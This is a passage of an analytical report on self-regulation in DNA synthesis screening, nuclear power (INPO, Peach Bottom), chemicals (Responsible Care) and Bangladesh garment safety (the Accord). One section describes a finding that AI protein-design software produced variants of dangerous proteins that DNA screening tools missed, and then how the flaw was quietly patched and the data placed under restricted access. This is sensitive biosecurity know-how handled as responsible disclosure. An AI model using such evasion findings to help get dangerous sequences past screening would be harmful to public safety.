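The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American charity that works on nuclear and biological dangers, is outside the DNA synthesis industry. In 2020 it and the World Economic Forum called for a common screening tool that companies anywhere could use. At the time, each company was compiling its own list of dangerous sequences. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that a customer could therefore try several companies in the hope that one would miss the danger. The IGSC had a shared database but could set rules only for companies that chose to join.

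NTI developed the tool with experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America, then set up a separate organisation to look after it. That organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), launched in Munich on 15 February 2024, with headquarters planned for Geneva (NTI, 2024). According to Zakaria and colleagues, one of whom works for IBBIS, the choice of Switzerland was meant to keep the tool from looking like any one country's instrument. NTI, an American charity, could not easily have offered that reassurance itself, especially to Chinese companies.

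IBBIS is a Swiss foundation whose registered purpose, according to StiftungSchweiz's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) Foundation*, is to protect science and reduce the risk of catastrophes from the deliberate or accidental misuse of biology. A foundation has no members, so DNA companies do not vote on its budget or rules as they can in a trade association. IBBIS's leader, Piers Millett, was previously deputy head of the office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science*, a page of advice for donors, recommended unrestricted gifts to cover the first three years. Such funding makes IBBIS more independent of the DNA companies than the IGSC is, though it still has to satisfy its donors.

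Its main tool, the Common Mechanism, is open-source software that small companies can use for free, although they still need someone who can judge the flagged orders. Customers often regard their DNA designs as trade secrets, and a company can run the software on its own computers without showing an order to anyone else. SecureDNA compares each order with a list of hazards while both are encrypted, so the customer's design stays private and nobody can read the list as a guide to dangerous sequences.

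IBBIS also works on standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for synthetic DNA in 2024, but Peresson (2025) noted in an IBBIS presentation, *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, that the standard gives few details on screening. IBBIS has been developing guidance to fill the gap and runs a consortium in which companies and others try to agree on minimum expectations. In June 2026, ISO registered preliminary work on a new part of the standard, on screening (ISO, 2026).

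Companies can ignore all of this, because IBBIS cannot inspect their orders, fine them for not screening or make anyone adopt its software. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* acknowledges that providers need further incentives, particularly outside the United States. IBBIS is therefore mainly a convenor, a drafter of standards and a supplier of tools. Its one real power is to refuse access to hazardous information in its care.

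### Rivals repair a shared weakness

IBBIS acquired that power through a project that began at Microsoft in late 2023. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that AI software could design variants of dangerous proteins that screening tools did not reliably detect. The weakness affected several competing tools, so a public announcement would have put all their users at risk.

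The researchers borrowed a practice from computer security, where people who discover a flaw keep it confidential until a repair is ready. They worked in secret for ten months with screening providers, DNA companies and biosecurity organisations. The team included scientists from IBBIS, from IDT and Twist Bioscience, which compete to sell DNA, and from Aclid, Battelle and Raytheon BBN, which work on screening. They distributed the repairs before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. According to Epstein and colleagues, the repaired software flagged 97% of the malicious sequences in a second round. This was a computer study, so it did not establish how many of the variants would have worked as real proteins. In later tests, performance still varied between tools.

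This was pooling, as with the SNP map, and each provider got a better product. AI companies that find a weakness their models share have a similar reason to tell each other.

Publication was harder to settle. Other scientists needed the data to check and extend the work, but the data could also have helped an attacker. Microsoft consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations, some of which wanted full openness while others urged restraint. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise:

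- The researchers sorted the data and software into tiers according to the potential for harm.
- A scientist who wants access applies to IBBIS with proof of identity, an affiliation and an intended use, and an expert committee reviews the request.
- Approved users sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.
- IBBIS can release material more widely once the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can no longer do the job.

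Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the arrangement permanently. This protects IBBIS better than an annual grant would, because a donor who dislikes a decision cannot decline to renew an endowment. *Science* accepted restricted access as a condition of publishing the paper, which Microsoft believes was a first for a leading journal.

The arrangement is less independent in that IBBIS scientists helped produce the study, and IBBIS now decides who may see the data needed to challenge it. The expert committee reduces this problem if its members had no part in the study. IBBIS was still a better choice than any screening company, which would have decided whether its competitors could examine the weakness.

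### Law takes over the checking

For most of this period, governments relied on voluntary rules too. The US guidance of 2010 had no legal force, though a 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most companies followed it. In 2024 the Biden administration went further and told scientists with federal grants to buy only from providers that declared their own compliance. President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025, nine days after the first requirements were due to take effect. He set a deadline of 90 days, but the replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime, according to Epstein and colleagues, some researchers did not know which rules applied. The IGSC's protocol remained in place throughout, which is one advantage of an agreement that does not depend on the administration in office.

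The new policy, issued on 5 November 2026, assigns much of the work that the industry had left undone to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences, verify screening software and test suppliers with simulated attacks. Certified suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, as IGSC members already did. A new machine that prints DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that verified software has not authorised. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution.

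The policy takes full effect in October 2027, if NIST can afford to carry it out. According to Wang Fang's Chinese-language report *The United States Introduces New Rules on Synthetic DNA* (2026), Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification but doubted that the funding would arrive. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules do not cover DNA printers already in use.

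The policy also doesn't cover privately funded buyers, who account for an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier with both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone. But the original commercial problem remains in a smaller part of the market, because a supplier that sells only to privately funded buyers can still save money by screening no one.

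Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole US market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced one in January 2026. The other, introduced on 31 August, was still in a House committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Major DNA companies support legislation, which makes sense because they already pay for screening and compete with firms that do not. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that large companies can also absorb the cost of regulation more easily than small ones, so the rules might protect them from new competitors. Public standards and cheap screening services would reduce that danger, which is a reason to keep free tools such as the Common Mechanism even where screening becomes compulsory.

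The United Kingdom published guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024, but Mehta and Hopkins found no enforcement comparable to the American funding condition. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would cover every company that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the European Union, regardless of who funds the customer. National authorities would audit providers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to pass in 2027.

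Law is therefore reinforcing the voluntary rules while replacing voluntary enforcement. The American policy keeps the basic checks companies agreed on in 2009, but a government agency will test whether they work, and buyers will risk losing money. Companies' own commitments still matter elsewhere. China has no national screening rules, but two of its big DNA makers, BGI and Tsingke, take part in the IGSC. They also have a commercial reason to meet American standards, because customers in the United States buy roughly 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA.

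## Industry self-policing: nuclear operators and chemical makers

American nuclear utilities and chemical companies organised themselves only after disasters, whereas DNA makers began screening orders before anyone had traced a disaster to synthetic DNA. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and by the end of the year the utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the American chemical industry's main trade association adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care.

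Both industries were protecting a reputation that their members shared. INPO's founding chairman said that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", and Rees (1994) titled a history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

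Nuclear operators funded and governed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) themselves, and chemical makers did the same with Responsible Care, so neither programme had a neutral convenor or an independent verifier. Rees nevertheless credits INPO with transforming nuclear safety, while economists have found no sign that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

### Inspection by colleagues

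INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each nuclear plant roughly every two years. The team includes INPO staff and employees of other utilities, so people who run reactors elsewhere help judge how the plant is run. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, some 13,000 experts have taken part.

The visitors watch the staff at work and present their findings to the utility's chief executive in person. INPO also grades the plant. In the 1980s the worst grade was 5, and INPO would usually respond to a poor grade with a follow-up visit and an early return of the full team.

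INPO shares its grades with the other utilities but not with the public. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* describes a conference of utility chief executives at which every plant receives its grade. A chief executive who has neglected a plant therefore has to sit among peers whose businesses an accident there would damage. INPO's confidentiality differs from the Red Cross's because the other parties to the agreement learn the verdict. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes a utility chairman who called the chief executives' involvement "the key to the success of INPO".

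The industry's insurer can see more than the grades. In 1984 Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that the utilities own, agreed to cover one utility only if INPO sent the insurer every evaluation. An insurer with that information can charge more for a badly run plant. The mutual's other members have reason to want this, since they would share the cost of a claim.

INPO cannot close a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can.

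INPO also stays out of politics. Its chief executive Jim Ellis told World Nuclear News that it "cannot act as an advocate" for the industry, and the utilities have a separate organisation, the Nuclear Energy Institute, to represent them in Washington. INPO still answers to the firms it inspects, which could make it lenient.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's conduct at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a good test of whether it would confront a member. The evidence is a twelve-page letter, marked private and confidential, from INPO's president, Zack Pate. Austin, an executive at the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

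Pate's chronology begins in December 1984, when an INPO team found declining performance and told the chief executive. A year later a second team gave the plant the worst grade, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 INPO sent a smaller team to check progress, and Pate met privately with the company's two most senior executives. That October the grade improved slightly, to 4. The NRC was also worried by then, and its chairman met the chief executive the following month.

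None of this fixed the problem. On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a report that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room, and a week later it ordered the plant to shut down. The report came from six General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make its operators more professional. They had already told the company's management, without success.

INPO had trouble getting the full story even after the shutdown. In December 1987 Philadelphia Electric at first refused to let it see the records of an internal investigation. Pate insisted, and INPO's reviewer found a seven-inch stack of interview notes. Witnesses described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights at work, and one recalled a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

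On 11 January 1988 Pate bypassed the managers and wrote to the company's board. He blamed senior managers for years of low standards and wrote that operators and the plant's manager had lost their jobs, but nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He asked the company to give copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. According to a later NRC record, the company's revised plan for reopening the plant incorporated two of his three recommendations, including one for major changes in corporate culture.

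The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, mostly for replacement power and work on the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That figure included the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed.

INPO was therefore willing to confront a member, and its inspectors recognised a badly run plant early. But 27 months passed between its first warning and the shutdown. The time until someone responds to a breach is what matters in the earlier example of two rivals, and by that measure INPO was slow. The insurer was entitled to the reports throughout, yet Pate's chronology records no action by the insurer. When Pate wrote his harshest letter, the NRC had already kept the plant closed for nine months.

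### Better figures and a corroded reactor

American reactors performed much better after INPO's creation. A year after Three Mile Island, they ran about 60% of the time, according to Claims Journal. In the three years to 2010, they produced more than 90% of the electricity they could have made running constantly at full power.

It is hard to know how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, while the utilities gained experience and closed some of their worst plants. And a reactor's output is an imperfect guide to its safety, because an owner can produce more electricity in the short run by putting off an inspection.

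The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio showed the danger of doing that. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the pressure. The NRC had wanted the owner to inspect the lid by the end of 2001 but agreed to let the reactor run until February.

Corrosion on that scale takes years, so INPO's teams must have visited Davis-Besse while it was going on. Their regular peer reviews did not prevent it, and neither did the NRC, which had its own inspectors and the power to close the plant. Experienced visitors could recognise the warning signs at Peach Bottom, such as weak supervision and poor housekeeping, but a hidden fault in a plant with a good record is much harder for them to find.

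Critics object that, because of INPO's secrecy, people living near a reactor cannot learn its grade and nobody outside the industry can check whether INPO grades too generously. Campaigners tried to obtain some of INPO's safety reports from the NRC under freedom of information law, but lost in a federal appeals court in 1992. The court ruled that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had supplied voluntarily and would not normally publish.

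Confidentiality probably makes utilities more candid, and it may be why their chief executives tolerate blunt criticism. But Philadelphia Electric's managers were defensive for years despite it. Pate seems to have concluded that confidentiality was no longer helping, since he asked for his letter to go to the regulator.

### A velvet glove

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which ran Responsible Care, began in 1872 and had long worked to protect its members from harmful regulation. In the late 1990s, its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. Every member had to adopt Responsible Care, which consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 recommended practices.

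The codes listed activities that companies had to organise but set no targets for the results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider checked it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

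Expulsion from the chemical trade association would have been a weak threat anyway. Nash, writing on trade association codes, points out that firms can enjoy many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining. An expelled company would have lost the use of a label and access to some meetings, but it could still have operated its plants.

Supporters of the programme hoped that meetings would be enough. Companies could teach each other cheaper ways to cut waste, and managers might be embarrassed to lag behind their peers and in time see good environmental performance as part of their job. These hopes were reasonable, and INPO also relies on embarrassment. But at INPO's conference, chief executives see grades that other people have given their plants, while Responsible Care's members graded themselves.

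### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using reports of toxic emissions that American factories have to file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each plant they then calculated

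relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions,

where the expected figure came from the plant's size, its line of business and the year. A positive score means that a plant was dirtier than others of its kind. A firm's score is the average for its plants, weighted by size.

In 1990, firms were more likely to be members if they were dirtier, worked in dirtier lines of business, or were large with well-known names. Over the next six years, members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. The gap was 0.045 a year, about a ninth of the typical variation (one standard deviation) in firms' yearly changes.

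A second comparison used total emissions before and after the programme began. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 among members, even though the programme promised improvement. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so members were getting cleaner too.

King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that membership made firms worse. Careful firms might report their emissions more fully and so look dirtier than they are. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect.

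Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to overcome this problem with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. A simple comparison can mislead because firms choose whether to join, and their reasons for joining may also affect how much they pollute. The two economists therefore looked for influences on a firm's decision that should not directly affect pollution at the plant studied. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, but it would not by itself reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's emissions still differ from those of similar plants outside the programme, membership is a more likely cause.

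They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing three to four years of progress.

The size of that effect is less certain than its direction. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by the same economists, used a smaller sample and found no difference in pollution per employee on average, though some versions of the analysis showed increases of 7 to 9%. The method also assumes that firms do not transfer cleaner technology between their plants. But none of these results suggests that the programme reduced pollution overall.

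Accidents may be an exception. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. This is plausible because an explosion is expensive for the company that suffers it, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people, so companies had more reason to follow advice on preventing accidents than on reducing pollution.

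### Why poor performers want the label

King and Lenox found that dirtier firms joined, a pattern economists call adverse selection. If outsiders cannot tell good members from bad ones, membership most helps firms with poor records, because they face more lawsuits, protests and inspections and can use it to claim that they follow accepted practice.

Suppose the label is worth 10 to a clean company and 20 to a dirty one. The paperwork costs each company 1, and cleaning up would cost the dirty company another 30. With no checks, the clean company gains 9 by joining, and the dirty company gains 19 by joining without cleaning up. If the dirty company joined and cleaned up, it would lose 11.

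Now suppose an inspector catches a false claim with probability q, and the company then loses the label. Joining without cleaning up is worth

20(1 − q) − 1 = 19 − 20q.

This is positive unless q is above 95%, so the dirty company will usually take the chance. If it must also pay a penalty of 40 when caught, its expected gain falls to 19 − 60q, and inspection deters it once q is above about 32%.

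Even then, the dirty company will leave the programme rather than clean up, because leaving costs nothing and cleaning up costs a net 11. It will clean up only if staying outside costs more than 11. Losing its insurance or licence would cost a nuclear utility much more than that, but most chemical companies operated without belonging to Responsible Care.

Adverse selection could in theory destroy a label, as dirty firms join and clean ones leave to protect their reputations. King and Lenox found no sign of this between 1991 and 1996, when the membership stayed much the same. Large, well-known companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, so they may have been willing to stay and put up with some free riders.

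### What certification changed

By 2002 the association had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 all members needed certification from an outside body. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with helping the programme to "achieve its promise".

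Later studies have not supported this. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared members with non-members before and after certification became compulsory, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

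These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that the programme lacked more than outside checks. A likely reason for the lack of a clear benefit is that a certifier can confirm that a company has a management system without finding out whether it pollutes less. A company that pays its own certifier may also prefer a lenient one.

### Reputation, inspection and a regulator

INPO's greater success is often attributed to a shared reputation, real inspections and a credible regulator. The table compares the two programmes on these conditions and two others.

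| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 | Responsible Care from 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms share a reputation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders check each firm | Yes, INPO staff and peers | No | Yes, certifiers |
| A regulator stands behind the programme | Yes | No | No |
| Nearly every firm belongs | Yes | No, fewer than a tenth in 1990 | No |
| Members compete little with each other | Yes | No | No |

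A shared reputation cannot explain the difference, because both industries had one, but it may explain why the programmes began. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to the others after a major crisis, and less once the industry had its own programme. Responsible Care therefore seems to have given companies the protection they wanted without making them pollute less. Some of that protection was deserved if the programme did prevent accidents.

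Nuclear utilities were less able than chemical makers to improve their image without improving their plants. They could not have explained away another meltdown, but few people would notice if a chemical plant's emissions fell more slowly than its neighbour's.

Inspection mattered at INPO, but the later history of Responsible Care suggests that inspection alone is not enough. Its quality may also matter. By watching a night shift, twenty people who know how to run a reactor can learn things that a certifier will not find in a company's procedures.

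Peach Bottom is the best evidence that the regulator mattered. INPO had already inspected the plant, graded it and shamed its managers, but the company did not change enough until the NRC closed the plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one of those cases ended in a shutdown. Chemical companies had to obey pollution laws, but no agency would punish them for failing to follow the association's codes.

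It is still difficult to tell how much the regulator mattered, because the comparison covers only two industries and they differed in other ways. Rees also points to the small number of nuclear companies and to government regulation that limited competition between them. A utility with a local monopoly could show a visitor from another utility how it ran its reactor without losing customers. Chemical companies had trade secrets to protect, and antitrust law limited how far their association could punish members.

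The two programmes suggest which jobs an industry can do for itself. Nuclear operators were good at finding each other's mistakes, and an outsider would have struggled to match their knowledge. They were much less effective at making a stubborn member change. Chemical companies could draft and spread sensible advice, but they wrote rules vague enough for any member to meet and then assessed their own compliance.

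Keeping inspection separate from lobbying probably helps. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies create a safety institute like INPO. The commission thought the American Petroleum Institute's role as the industry's main lobbyist compromised its work on safety standards, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. A new institute would still have had to send employees of one oil company to inspect another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, would face the same difficulty if its members tried to inspect each other.

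## Factory safety in Bangladesh, and auditors paid by those they audit

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed about 1,130 people. Most of them worked in the building's garment factories, making clothes for Western companies. Commercial auditors had visited at least two of those factories. Like the certifiers of Responsible Care, they compared each company with a code of good practice, and nobody had asked them to check whether the building could hold a factory.

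### What the audits of Rana Plaza left out

The owner put up the building in 2006 on a former pond, without proper approvals, for shops and offices. It was too weak for the weight and vibration of industrial machines, but the owner let garment factories move in, added two floors and had almost finished another.

Doorey (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, uses court records to follow one buyer, the Canadian retailer Loblaw. Loblaw provided about half the work of New Wave, a company that employed more than 1,600 people at Rana Plaza. In 2011 Loblaw hired the inspection firm Bureau Veritas to check New Wave against Loblaw's supplier code. The basic audit cost $1,200, which the factory paid. Bureau Veritas would also have checked the building's construction for another $2,000, but Loblaw chose the basic audit.

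Even the basic audits of 2011 and 2012 found 30 violations between them, and both times the auditors noted that the factory's licence was missing. The 2011 report included photographs of illegally built floors that jutted out over the original building. Neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas followed up on any of the violations.

An Indian affiliate of the German firm TÜV Rheinland audited another factory in the building, Phantom Apparel, in June 2012, according to the OECD. *More for show than safety*, by the Berlin legal charity ECCHR, says the audit report described the quality of the construction as good, though the auditors were not asked to assess the structure. ECCHR brought a complaint against the company and argues that the auditors also missed child labour and forced overtime. Mediation failed in 2018. ECCHR's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory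 audits* (2018) reports that the German official who handled the complaint recommended discussing whether factory owners should pay for audits at all.

Who paid the auditor explains only part of the failure, because Loblaw chose the auditor and the audit's scope, then ignored the violations the auditor reported. But other evidence suggests that who pays affects what auditors find. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors. Several felt more pressure when the factory appointed and paid them than when a brand did, and some gave examples of clients asking them to delete findings or pass on the serious ones orally. Human Rights Watch also cites a study of 16,795 audits in 66 countries, in which auditors found fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. This correlation doesn't show that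 payment caused the difference, since well-run factories may be more willing to pay for an audit.

The courts also gave auditors little reason to be careful. Survivors and relatives sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario for about C$2 billion. In 2017 a judge dismissed the case, finding that Loblaw had no duty to protect New Wave's workers and no control over their conditions. The judge also ordered the plaintiffs to pay the two companies about C$2.3 million in legal costs. The appeal court upheld the dismissal of the claim against Loblaw a year later, according to *Ontario Court Holds Law of Bangladesh Applies to Rana Plaza Collapse Claim*. Doorey objects that if Loblaw had no influence over its suppliers, its code of conduct could never have protected anyone.

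### The agreement that brands had turned down

The collapse surprised few people who knew the industry. A similar building, the Spectrum sweater factory, had collapsed in 2005 and killed 65 workers. By April 2010 unions and labour charities had drawn up a list of demands for Western buyers, beginning with an urgent review of every multi-storey factory. The unions and charities met several brands over the following year, but most buyers lost interest each time a factory fire dropped out of the news.

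The clothing company Gap helped write one draft agreement. In October 2012 it decided to monitor its own suppliers instead, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, one of the charities involved. Two companies, PVH of the United States and Tchibo of Germany, signed that year, but the agreement needed more large buyers to take effect. No others joined in 2012, even after a fire at the Tazreen factory killed 112 workers in November.

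Some big retailers, including Walmart, Carrefour and Tesco, had meanwhile backed a rival plan with GIZ, the German government's development agency. GIZ began talking to the unions and charities about combining the two plans, and the parties agreed to meet in Geneva on 29 April 2013. Rana Plaza collapsed five days before the meeting. The talks went ahead but produced no text that everyone could accept, so on 5 May the unions and charities issued a revised version of their own agreement, called the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Loblaw was among the companies that signed it that month.

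Campaigners and unions, not a neutral convenor, wrote the Accord. Brands that had refused similar terms for years accepted them once refusing became embarrassing. The advertisers who left the Do Not Track talks did not face similar pressure.

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract with these main terms:

- Brands and unions had equal numbers on the steering committee, up to three seats each. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, provided a neutral chair.
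- The charities that had backed the earlier agreement could sign as witnesses, without a seat on the committee.
- The committee appointed a chief safety inspector, who could not work for a company, union or factory at the same time. Without clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence, it could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports.
- The inspector had two weeks to send each report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands, and no more than six weeks to publish it.
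- Brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs by fixed deadlines. If a supplier would not cooperate, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.
- Brands also had to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable for the factory, for example through better prices, loans or direct payments.
- Disputes went to the committee, which had 21 days to decide, and then on appeal to binding arbitration. A court in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

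The Accord also required brands to make their suppliers let workers refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they reasonably believed to be unsafe. This clause responded to what had happened at Rana Plaza. Officials ordered everyone out the day before the collapse because of cracks in the columns, but the owner announced that engineers had approved the building, and managers told the workers to come back.

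Each brand funded the inspections in proportion to how much it bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. The factories neither chose nor paid the inspector, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest. The inspector was less independent of the brands, which might have preferred findings that cost little to fix, but the brands shared control of the budget with the unions and could not stop a report.

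Acting together also gave the brands more power over the factories. Suppose repairs cost a factory $250,000 and it earns $500,000 a year in profit. A brand that accounts for a tenth of that profit can threaten to take away $50,000 a year, and the owner may prefer to lose the customer. If the brands that signed account for 70%, the owner stands to lose $350,000 in the first year, more than the repairs cost. A brand acting alone might also have ended up paying for the repairs, while its competitors kept buying from the same, now safer, factory.

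### Repairs since 2013

The Accord covered factories with about 2.5 million workers, according to *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* by IndustriALL, one of the two global union federations that signed the Accord. By June 2026 the inspection programme covered 1,773 factories, and its inspectors had found 156,325 fire, electrical and structural hazards. The table uses figures from the *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) by the RMG Sustainability Council, which now runs the inspections. The last column adds repairs that factories have reported but inspectors have not yet checked.

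| Hazard | Findings | Inspectors confirm repair | Confirmed or reported by the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fire, electrical and structural hazards | 156,325 | 81% | 88% |
| Escape routes | 25,559 | 75% | 89% |
| Fire alarms and detectors | 3,324 | 55% | 66% |
| Sprinklers and other fire suppression | 2,896 | 52% | 63% |
| Boilers (counted separately) | 23,871 | 13% | 73% |

The overall figure of 81% overstates the programme's progress, because it counts a small electrical fault the same as a missing sprinkler system. Factories are furthest behind on the expensive equipment that would matter most in a fire. Some of the backlog is recent, since inspectors found 60,413 of the hazards on return visits. Still, inspectors confirmed more than 120,000 repairs in person, far more than the earlier audits could show. The number of lives these repairs saved is harder to estimate, because there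 is no comparable group of uninspected factories.

The Accord's inspectors did not check boilers until one exploded at a factory called Multifabs in 2017. Their published reports had listed other hazards there, more than 40 of which were still uncorrected in August 2016. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design* criticises TÜV Rheinland for auditing the same factory without mentioning those public findings. That criticism of the commercial audit is fair, but the explosion came from equipment that the Accord's independent inspectors had also left out.

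### Two brands in arbitration

In 2016 IndustriALL and another federation, UNI, took two brands to arbitration. They argued that the brands had failed to make suppliers finish repairs on time and had not negotiated terms that would let the suppliers afford the work. The case tested whether workers' representatives could enforce the contract against a company thousands of miles away.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that in September 2017 the three arbitrators rejected the brands' objection that the claims could not go ahead, but kept the brands' names secret. One brand settled in December and the other in January, before a hearing planned for March 2018. IndustriALL reported that the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for the unions' work in supply chains. IndustriALL's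 *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) puts the two brands' combined payments for repairs at more than $2.3 million. The arbitrators closed both cases in July.

Two million dollars spread over 150 factories is at most about $13,000 each, too little to buy many sprinkler systems. But the money came from brands that did not own the factories, and it was more than the Rana Plaza plaintiffs got from Loblaw.

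Arbitration was a slow way to deal with hazards that could kill people at any time. The two cases took about seventeen and fifteen months from filing to settlement. Because the parties settled, the arbitrators never decided how much a brand must do to make repairs affordable, so there was no ruling to guide later disputes. Keeping the two companies' names secret also spared them the bad publicity that had persuaded brands to sign.

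### A rival programme without the unions

Several large North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, stayed out of the Accord and founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. The Alliance also inspected factories, published results and could cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs. It differed from the Accord mainly in who controlled it. The unions were not parties to the agreement and did not have an equal share of its board seats, so they could not have taken Walmart to arbitration as they took the two Accord brands.

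Many factories sold to members of both programmes. In August 2014 the Accord rejected the Alliance's inspection reports for some of these factories. The Alliance's chair, Ellen Tauscher, called for a solution and listed reducing the cost and burden on factories among the remaining work (*Statement by Alliance Chair Ellen Tauscher*, 2014). The complaint was reasonable, since a factory gains nothing from having two teams of engineers measure the same columns. But the Accord's contract required its own inspector's staff to inspect every factory at least once, even where a member company already had a good programme. Accepting reports from a company-controlled body would have weakened that rule.

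It is difficult to tell from the repairs which programme worked better, because a shared factory that fixed its wiring could count as a success for both, and each programme had a reason to keep up with the other. The clearest advantage of the Accord's design is that someone other than the brands could complain when a brand broke its promise. In a programme run by companies alone, a slow brand answers mainly to other brands, which may be slow too.

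### Objections, and the handover to a local body

Cost was a constant source of conflict. The brands paid for inspections, but the factory owner usually had to pay for a new staircase or fire door first and then try to recover the money through prices. The contract required brands to make this work feasible but didn't specify an amount, and buyers who compete on price have an obvious reason to interpret such a clause narrowly. The unions' two cases were partly about this clause.

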